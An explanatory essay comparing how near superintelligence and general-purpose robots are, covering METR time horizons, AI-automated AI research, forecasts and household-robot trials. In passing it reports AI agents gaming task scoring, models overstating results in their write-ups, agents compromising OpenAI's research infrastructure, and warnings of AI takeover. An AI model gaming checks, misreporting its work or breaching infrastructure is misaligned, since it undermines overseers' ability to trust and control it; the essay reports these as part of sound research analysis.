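# Robotics or Superintelligence: Which Is Nearer, and Which Matters More for Research

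## What exactly is being compared?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different physical tasks, in places nobody has set up for it, without retraining for each one. Neither exists as of December 2026. Companies are trying to build both, and the two efforts overlap because the newest robots run on the same kind of neural network as chatbots. Which one will arrive first and which would speed up scientific research more both depend a good deal on what counts as "arriving" and "speeding up research."

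### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this wording among several decades of rival definitions. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. The definition also does not require a body, so a superintelligence could run entirely in a data centre and affect the world only through text, code and instructions to people.

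Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence, and there is less agreement about where it sits. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it across ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the share of people the system beats on each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. It would still fall short of superintelligence, because the sample consists of ordinary adults, few of them leading physicists, and matching people is much less than greatly exceeding them.

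Today's models fit neither description neatly. They are far better than most people at some kinds of intellectual work and worse at others, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes models from 2024 that solved complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". Such examples quickly become outdated, but the unevenness has persisted.

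People disagree about whether physical skill belongs in these definitions. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak included it in his test, in which a machine must go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators (the motors and gears that move a robot's joints). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that leaving the body out amounts to a value judgement about which work matters.

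*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. If those tasks include folding clothes, superintelligence cannot arrive before a machine can fold clothes, and the order follows from the definition rather than from evidence. This is a reason to leave physical tasks out of the definition when comparing superintelligence with robotics.

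### General-purpose robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts about five million robots in factories, more than 600,000 of them installed in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The official definition, given in IFR's *Industrial robots*, describes such a machine as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". "Multipurpose" here means only that an engineer can reprogram a welding arm for something else; until then, it repeats the same task. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. They note that most industrial robots in use either follow scripts like this one or rely on teleoperation, where a person controls the machine from a distance.

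Some machines, such as robot vacuums and self-driving cars, perceive and decide for themselves, but only within one job. Boston Dynamics' warehouse robot Stretch unloads heavy boxes from a container without help, but an employee has to bring it to the right container. A general-purpose robot would move between jobs and settings much as a person does. *On the Horizon*, a 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, likens this change to computers' shift from single-task devices to devices for many tasks. Transfer matters most, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. A robot that folds the same six towels in the laboratory where it trained has shown very little transfer.

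Humanoids, robots of roughly human shape, get most of the publicity, but the word implies nothing about how many things a robot can do. Even the shape is hard to define. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) discusses a US Senate bill that covers any robot with a head, torso, arms and legs "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette", which would leave courts to decide whether a two-armed robot on wheels counts. Humanoids can now mix cocktails and run marathons, but TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* (2026), a report from a robotics summit in Boston, says they are a long way from doing many different jobs on command.

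*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, points out that most physical equipment is designed for human workers, so early general-purpose robots may well be humanoid, with better-suited shapes replacing them later. For this comparison, though, a wheeled base with two arms would count just as well if it could do the work.

Superintelligence has to be far better than the best people, whereas a general-purpose robot needs only the competence of an ordinary adult, and perhaps a slow one. Rivière and Denain find that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and consider this tolerable for many jobs because a robot can work twenty hours a day. Since the standard for robots is lower, they could come first even if physical skill is harder to engineer than thinking.

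### Three thresholds

"Feasible in the near term" could mean that a working prototype exists, that the technology works reliably, or that many people use it. For robots, these milestones can be many years apart.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, published a set of challenges for humanoids, such as buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up, or opening a door with a key. Robots beat the test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultest test for humanoid robots*. This was surprising, but the robots were prototypes. When the company Physical Intelligence took on these challenges, its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, by Rivière and Denain's account. Commercial warehouse robots that pick and move goods succeed over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that makes a thousand attempts a day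 would fail once at 99.9%, ten times at 99%, and 480 times at 52%, often enough that someone would have to stay beside it all day.

Rivière and Denain grade each task on a five-step scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. The scale runs from fragments of a prototype to reliable commercial use, but the top grade doesn't require wide use, so a few machines doing paid work can earn it. Getting from a prototype to wide use can take a very long time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay, that Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

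Software mostly avoids the delay of mass production. Forethought argues that as soon as a developer has trained a powerful AI system, it will be possible to run millions of copies in parallel, whereas a perfect humanoid would still be years away from its millionth unit. The copies need computer chips, which also have to be manufactured, but the chips already in data centres can run a new model the day it is ready. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year to that point, according to the market researcher Counterpoint, whose figures appear in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, a million more would take over 15 years, though output is growing, so the real wait should be shorter.

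A robot's control software, on the other hand, can be copied instantly. If someone solved robot control tomorrow, every suitable existing robot could improve within days, and the shortage would then be of bodies. So which is nearer may depend on the threshold. Robots could reach the prototype stage first and still be far behind in numbers.

### Two meanings of "enabler"

Calling a technology a critical enabler for research also combines two questions, one of which is about scarcity. Research requires thinking, such as choosing a question or interpreting a result, and physical work, such as preparing samples or building apparatus. It also involves waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, which neither more thinking nor more physical work can shorten directly. The research leverage of either input is how much more a research group would get done if it had ten times as much of that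 input for free. Leverage varies enormously between fields. For example, a pure mathematician has no use for ten robots, and a chemistry group with a freezer full of untested compounds may have little use for more ideas. Forethought expects some kinds of technological progress to stay slow until physical production speeds up, because they need physical infrastructure for experiments.

The second question is which technology would help to produce the other. AI already helps to produce robots. In one design that GAO describes, a vision model recognises a coffee cup on a table and a language model breaks the task of fetching it into steps. Newer designs use a single network, a robot foundation model, trained to turn camera images and a spoken request directly into movements. Most of the help robots could give AI is still in the future. Robots that could build power stations and chip factories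 would give AI more energy and computing power.

These two questions can have different answers. Physical labour might be the scarcer input in most laboratories, but superintelligence could still be the quickest way to get more of it, either by designing better robots or through AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on an AI system's instructions.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known argument about which will arrive first dates from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers in the head, which is hard for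 people, and drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which is easy. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at the cat task until the 2010s.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for about a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people perceive and move superbly without noticing but are clumsy at abstract thought. Erdil thinks a skill's age is not enough to make it hard to engineer, because basic communication is old too, and computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that getting better at the skill must also have brought a large advantage in survival and reproduction, because only then would natural selection have kept improving it. People differ little in such skills, so a rough test is that machines should take over early where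 the best performers are far better than the typical person, as in mathematics. Erdil concluded that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later, events have so far followed that order.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. But AI researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or that look hopeless for both, like predicting stock prices. If those are left out, the remaining tasks will show the paradox whether or not it holds for all tasks. This seems right as a criticism of the paradox as a general law. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's claim about dexterity, which comes with a mechanism and a forecast that could have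 failed. Narayanan distrusts the mechanism too, though, and suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill.

The cat example also shows that the paradox can't reliably predict which tasks will stay hard for machines. Computer vision used to be a standard illustration of it, but performance at recognising objects rose sharply around 2012 and 2013. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, argues that the paradox rests on observation rather than theory, so enough data might overcome it. Physical skills also vary in difficulty for machines. Robots can dance and do backflips, which most people cannot. Dancing is comparatively simple for a machine because "the floor doesn't do anything", as one robotics executive says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*, while a bag of chips changes shape when a hand closes on it. Manipulation, which means grasping,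 moving and assembling objects, remains unsolved.

So the paradox gives some reason to expect machines to master reasoning before dexterity. It doesn't show when either will happen or how far apart they will be, and a breakthrough in robotics next year would not contradict it.

### Four positions

Forethought and Erdil both expect AI to come first. Forethought argues, without relying on evolution, that intellectual tasks, especially those in AI research, are less varied than physical ones, leave behind far more data to learn from, and avoid the frictions of the physical world.

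Hardly anyone argues outright that robots will come first. China comes closest in practice. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 that aims to turn the country's AI research towards physical applications. The plan is a bet about what is worth building, not a forecast that superintelligence will come later. The stronger case for robots first is the argument about unequal bars, together with surprises like Holson's.

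People might also expect capable robots and superintelligence to arrive together, especially if they regard them as one technology. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) treats embodied AGI as the overlap of human-level AI and robotics. It defines five levels, ending with a robot that can do every task without human intervention, and places the field in 2025 between levels one and two. Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Disagreements on AGI timelines* covers a related disagreement about whether AI will change the world mainly through superhuman researchers or through the automation of everyday mental and physical tasks. In the second case, machines that do mental work and machines that do physical work would spread together.

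The remaining position is that neither will arrive soon. Narayanan calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, suggesting that AI faces the same limits as people, such as the stock of available knowledge and the lack of quick feedback on which answers are good. AI results later in 2026 challenge that view, at least in mathematics, where a computer can often provide the feedback by checking a proof. On robots, Lambert predicted in 2023 that Tesla would not have a mass-market humanoid within 15 years. The position is easiest to defend if it means that neither will exist in large numbers soon, and someone who holds that version can still expect working prototypes of both within a few years.

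## How close is superintelligent AI?

In 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. The same year, researchers gave AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) six days to work on two open research questions, and the agents made little progress on either. Much of the disagreement about how close superintelligence is concerns how much weight to give each kind of result. The rest is about whether AI will soon improve itself fast enough to become superintelligent.

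### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) because benchmark scores gave little idea of what a model could do in practice.

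METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained computer tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI agent then gets six attempts at each task, and METR's staff check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the curve has the form

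p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β is larger if success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. With β equal to 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

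METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. In March 2025 it was about an hour. By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. The version that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results on a harder set. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months. If the faster rate continued, models would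 reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

The growth rate is more reliable than the 27-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could become 12 or 62. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the growth rate, but checking this would require data that METR has not published.

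A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with thirty-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But the best models had passed that easier range by March 2025, so it cannot explain the speed of progress since.

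Forecasters can easily overreact to a single measurement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then judged the January forecasts much too conservative. The November estimate of 27 hours, though based on harder tasks, is close to her original guess.

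### Past the human record

Time horizons compare AI with skilled professionals, so they can't show whether it has overtaken the best people in a field. Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because the best mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve them.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map scales volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

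In October an internal Anthropic model disproved two assumptions on which theoretical computer scientists had built much other work. The assumptions concerned how long it takes to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026) simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992 for the first problem and from 3 to 2.9995 for the second, which makes no practical difference but is enough to disprove the assumptions.

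The third result concerns multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, an operation modern AI performs constantly. The school method takes about n^3 steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). This required both a faster method and a proof that no method can do better. In the same month, people working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

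AI very likely exceeds the best people at some mathematics. But mathematicians had already posed the questions it answered, and a proof is either right or wrong, so a system can try many approaches and discard the failures. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires AI to exceed people in virtually all domains, including those where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

### AI research done by AI

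The main argument that superintelligence could come soon is about one domain, AI research. Better models do more of the research, which produces still better models, and so on. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides the loop into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort (which also includes computing power for experiments), and the effort produces a more capable model. For progress to keep accelerating without extra chips, each round of improvement has to take less time than the previous one. That may not happen, because good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the added difficulty outweighs the added labour, the loop still helps, but progress doesn't keep accelerating without extra chips.

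AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those ratings are too generous, the 26% figure is too high, though the rise since February could still be real.

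OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. They spent most of that effort on code, technical help and monitoring experiments, and very little on high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This sounds like a large staff of fast junior engineers who need regular direction, and OpenAI uses the term "research intern".

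None of this shows how much faster AI is improving as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question using internal data that outsiders don't normally see. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

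Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks the change in pace is more than a single jump, because unreleased models continue the faster trend. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and that the pace hasn't otherwise changed. A doubling is plausible, but so is a much smaller effect.

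### Tests of whole research projects

If AI is close to taking over AI research, it should be able to do good work when given a research question. Two groups tested this in 2026.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI based on a recent paper by human researchers. The paper introduced a training method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave the underlying problem to models that had never seen the paper, let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars, and measured how much of the human method's improvement they could match with their own methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and their results are not a fair test because they had already been exposed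 to the method.

The comparison is harsh on AI in one way, because Epoch chose a paper that was already known to have worked. Many human teams starting on the same problem would have found nothing as good. The comparison also covers only one problem, so a single lucky idea could have changed the result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the paper's original authors graded the output. This design avoids the narrowness of automatic scoring and the unreliability of ordinary peer review. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers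 are a very small sample, and the graders had already settled on their own approach to each question. Still, the results match OpenAI's internal data, in which agents build and run things well and leave the planning to people.

Current models also fall short of human employees at ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard used for an employee's work. The best two models scored 65% on average in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, and none met the standard for an employee.

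### The case for a short path, and the objections

The argument that superintelligence is only a few years away has four premises:

1. AI already does much of the engineering in AI research.
2. AI will soon be able to do the rest, including choosing questions and judging results.
3. Automated research will speed up progress a great deal, even though computing power is limited.
4. AI that becomes far better than people at AI research will also become far better at nearly all other intellectual work.

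None of these claims is absurd, and the one about engineering is close to established, though performance there is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's November data, in which agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

The case that superintelligent AI is close relies mainly on extending METR's time-horizon trend. The usual objection, which METR itself acknowledges, is that its tasks are not representative because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, whereas METR's best model succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks.

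The technology writer Ramez Naam tries to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates METR-style 80% horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks and compares them with company data on real work. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

A gap that large might still mean only a short delay. Thirty-three times is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's current rate. METR has also found exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels. If the horizon on real research tasks grows at the same rate, it will reach the same level a little later. But Naam says that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, and if that continues the gap will keep widening. Four months of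 data from one company is too little to settle the matter. Naam also considers the reply that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, which is hard to test because Anthropic has published less.

A more specific worry is that research judgement may be hard to train. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. It works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and even then people may disagree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of such skills. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse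 than people.

But models are improving at these tasks too, as Kinniment and colleagues found, and AI may not need excellent judgement if it can try far more ideas than people can. This works well in mathematics, but in AI research each try may need an expensive experiment, so poor judgement wastes computing power. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, is very confident that AI engineering will keep improving but accepts that there is little evidence of AI producing the rare insights that change a field.

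**Will automated research be much faster?** AI experiments need chips, and even a million automated researchers would have to share the same supply. If AI cannot speed up a share s of the time research takes, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole process can become at most 1/s times as fast. If waiting takes half the time, research can at most double in speed. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

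Davidson replies that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without hitting this limit, which rules out the strongest versions of the objection. The arithmetic supports a modest version of this reply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI accounts for a factor of 1.7 in METR's speed-up. If that is right, the share that AI can't speed up is at most 59%. It could be 50%, which would leave almost no room for further gains, or 5%, which would allow a twentyfold speed-up. Davidson agrees that computing power could become the limit later, and adds that some improvements may show up only in much larger training runs.

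Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data behind this debate are weaker than most people realise and recommend experiments to get better evidence. That seems right. Even if the loop never takes off, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, which would still bring superintelligence nearer.

Skill at AI research may not spread to everything else. Epoch AI has found signs of faster progress on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. An AI could become a superb AI researcher and remain mediocre at diplomacy, for example. It might work out how to train models for diplomacy, but it would still need some way to tell good diplomacy from bad, and some of the feedback would come only at the speed of real negotiations. Some researchers also think that real intelligence needs a body, but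 that is a separate dispute.

The premise about AI doing the rest of the research looks weakest in the near term. It depends on judgement, the ability that has improved least in AI and has the fewest tests. If AI acquires good research judgement, the other two disputed premises also become more plausible, because better-chosen experiments use less computing power and better judgement would be useful in every field.

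### Forecasts

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they concern different milestones.

The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, gives the nearest dates. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This second milestone is close to superintelligence, which differs only in requiring AI to be much better than those experts.

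METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest influence on this forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. So the forecast depends heavily on one estimate, whose plausible range is 1.3 to 3. The group had also previously expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%.

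The slowest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record at predicting events, answered 2047. This milestone excludes physical jobs, which need their own forecast, and is well below superintelligence, since a 90th-percentile lawyer is good but not extraordinary.

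Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. His warning is about losing control of AI and doesn't specify how capable the AI would be. A takeover would require very capable AI, but perhaps not AI that is superhuman at everything.

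| Source | Milestone | Date or probability | Full superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No, one field only |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Nearly |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Company goal for March 2028 | No, one field only |
| Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years | Not a measure of ability |
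| Forecasting Research Institute | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | No, a lower bar |

Davidson has also built a simple model of when full superintelligence will arrive. According to Lifland and colleagues, the model's estimate is about a year from now, but only if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. Davidson thinks that condition may or may not hold.

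Different definitions can't explain the whole spread in forecasts. Lifland and colleagues see a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is about twenty years before the panel's median dates for AI that beats good professionals at desk jobs, which is easier to build. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before the proofs of the summer and autumn and before METR's report, so its members might give earlier dates now, but the dates would have to be much earlier to match Lifland and colleagues' forecast.

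A deliberate slowdown could also delay superintelligence past the early dates. In summer 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks hardly matters to a forecast for 2050, but a year-long pause would move a forecast of late 2027 to late 2028.

On this evidence, an AI that outperforms human AI researchers by the end of 2028 seems quite possible, though the failures on open-ended projects make 2027 look early. Full superintelligence is harder to date, because it also depends on how fast progress is after that and how well it carries over to other fields. If the panel's medians are right, superintelligence will probably arrive after 2050, since the panel was forecasting something easier.

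## How close are general-purpose robots?

Checking whether a robot can fold a towel is easier than finding representative evidence of what it can do, because companies choose which videos to publish. Black (2026) warns in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that when humanoids do backflips or dance in unison, a person with a remote control or a preset program is usually controlling them. Surveys and tests that report failures as well as successes are much more useful than selected videos.

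### Epoch AI's 14 tasks

The February 2026 survey by Rivière and Denain covers five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three that mainly involve getting around. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape, then asked how often it succeeds, how fast it works, what it costs and whether it can handle new objects and places. They left out robots that follow a script or that a person controls.

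| Grade | What robots can do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting parcels; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
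| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

Only four of the 14 tasks had reached real use, and of those, only warehouse picking consists mainly of handling objects. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Amazon can design the warehouse around Vulcan, but a home robot would have to work in homes as they are and handle new items, such as a duvet, without retraining.

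The grades depend a good deal on how broadly Rivière and Denain define each task. Their cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, so it gets the lowest grade even though professional chefs already use a robot called Zippy to cook meat. In laundry, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them were good enough. Folding towels alone would probably have earned the top grade, but home laundry also includes jeans, on which Physical Intelligence reported 75% success, and inside-out T-shirts, which took its robot about twenty times as long as a person.

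Robotic furniture assembly is at an early stage by any definition. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

### Why getting around is easier

Rivière and Denain give three reasons why navigation is more forgiving than manipulation. First, small position errors rarely matter in navigation, so a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Second, a moving robot mostly tries to avoid touching things, whereas a robot picking up a glass has to grip it firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Third, training in simulation transfers to the real world more reliably for movement than for manipulation.

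Robots are better at getting around than at handling things, so they can work in some very hostile places and still have trouble in kitchens. Hydrus, a $45,000 underwater vehicle, inspects pipelines at depths of up to 300 metres, but it only has to film them. Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that such vehicles are well over 99% reliable, though nobody publishes official figures. This is unfortunate for research, because most physical work in a laboratory involves handling things.

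### Helix 2.5 and the 30 homes

Some of the February grades are probably out of date. *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids from the Californian company Figure tidying a bedroom together in two minutes. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the company's robots have also done warehouse work for 200 hours without human control, whereas the parcel-sorting demonstration in the Epoch survey lasted an hour. But Figure had trained these robots on data from the places where they would work, so neither demonstration tested transfer, which Rivière and Denain considered the main obstacle to useful robots.

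Figure tested this kind of transfer in September 2026. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its robots without any new training. The robots ran a new model called Helix 2.5. Other recent models, including Generalist's GEN-1.5 and Physical Intelligence's π0.7, also aim at transfer, but Figure published an unusually full set of results.

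Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, goes through Figure's write-up in detail. The robots attempted three chores, 140 times each. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds without following a fixed pattern. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore in time and nobody had to step in for safety.

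| Chore | Requirement | Time limit | Successes with human-behaviour data | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
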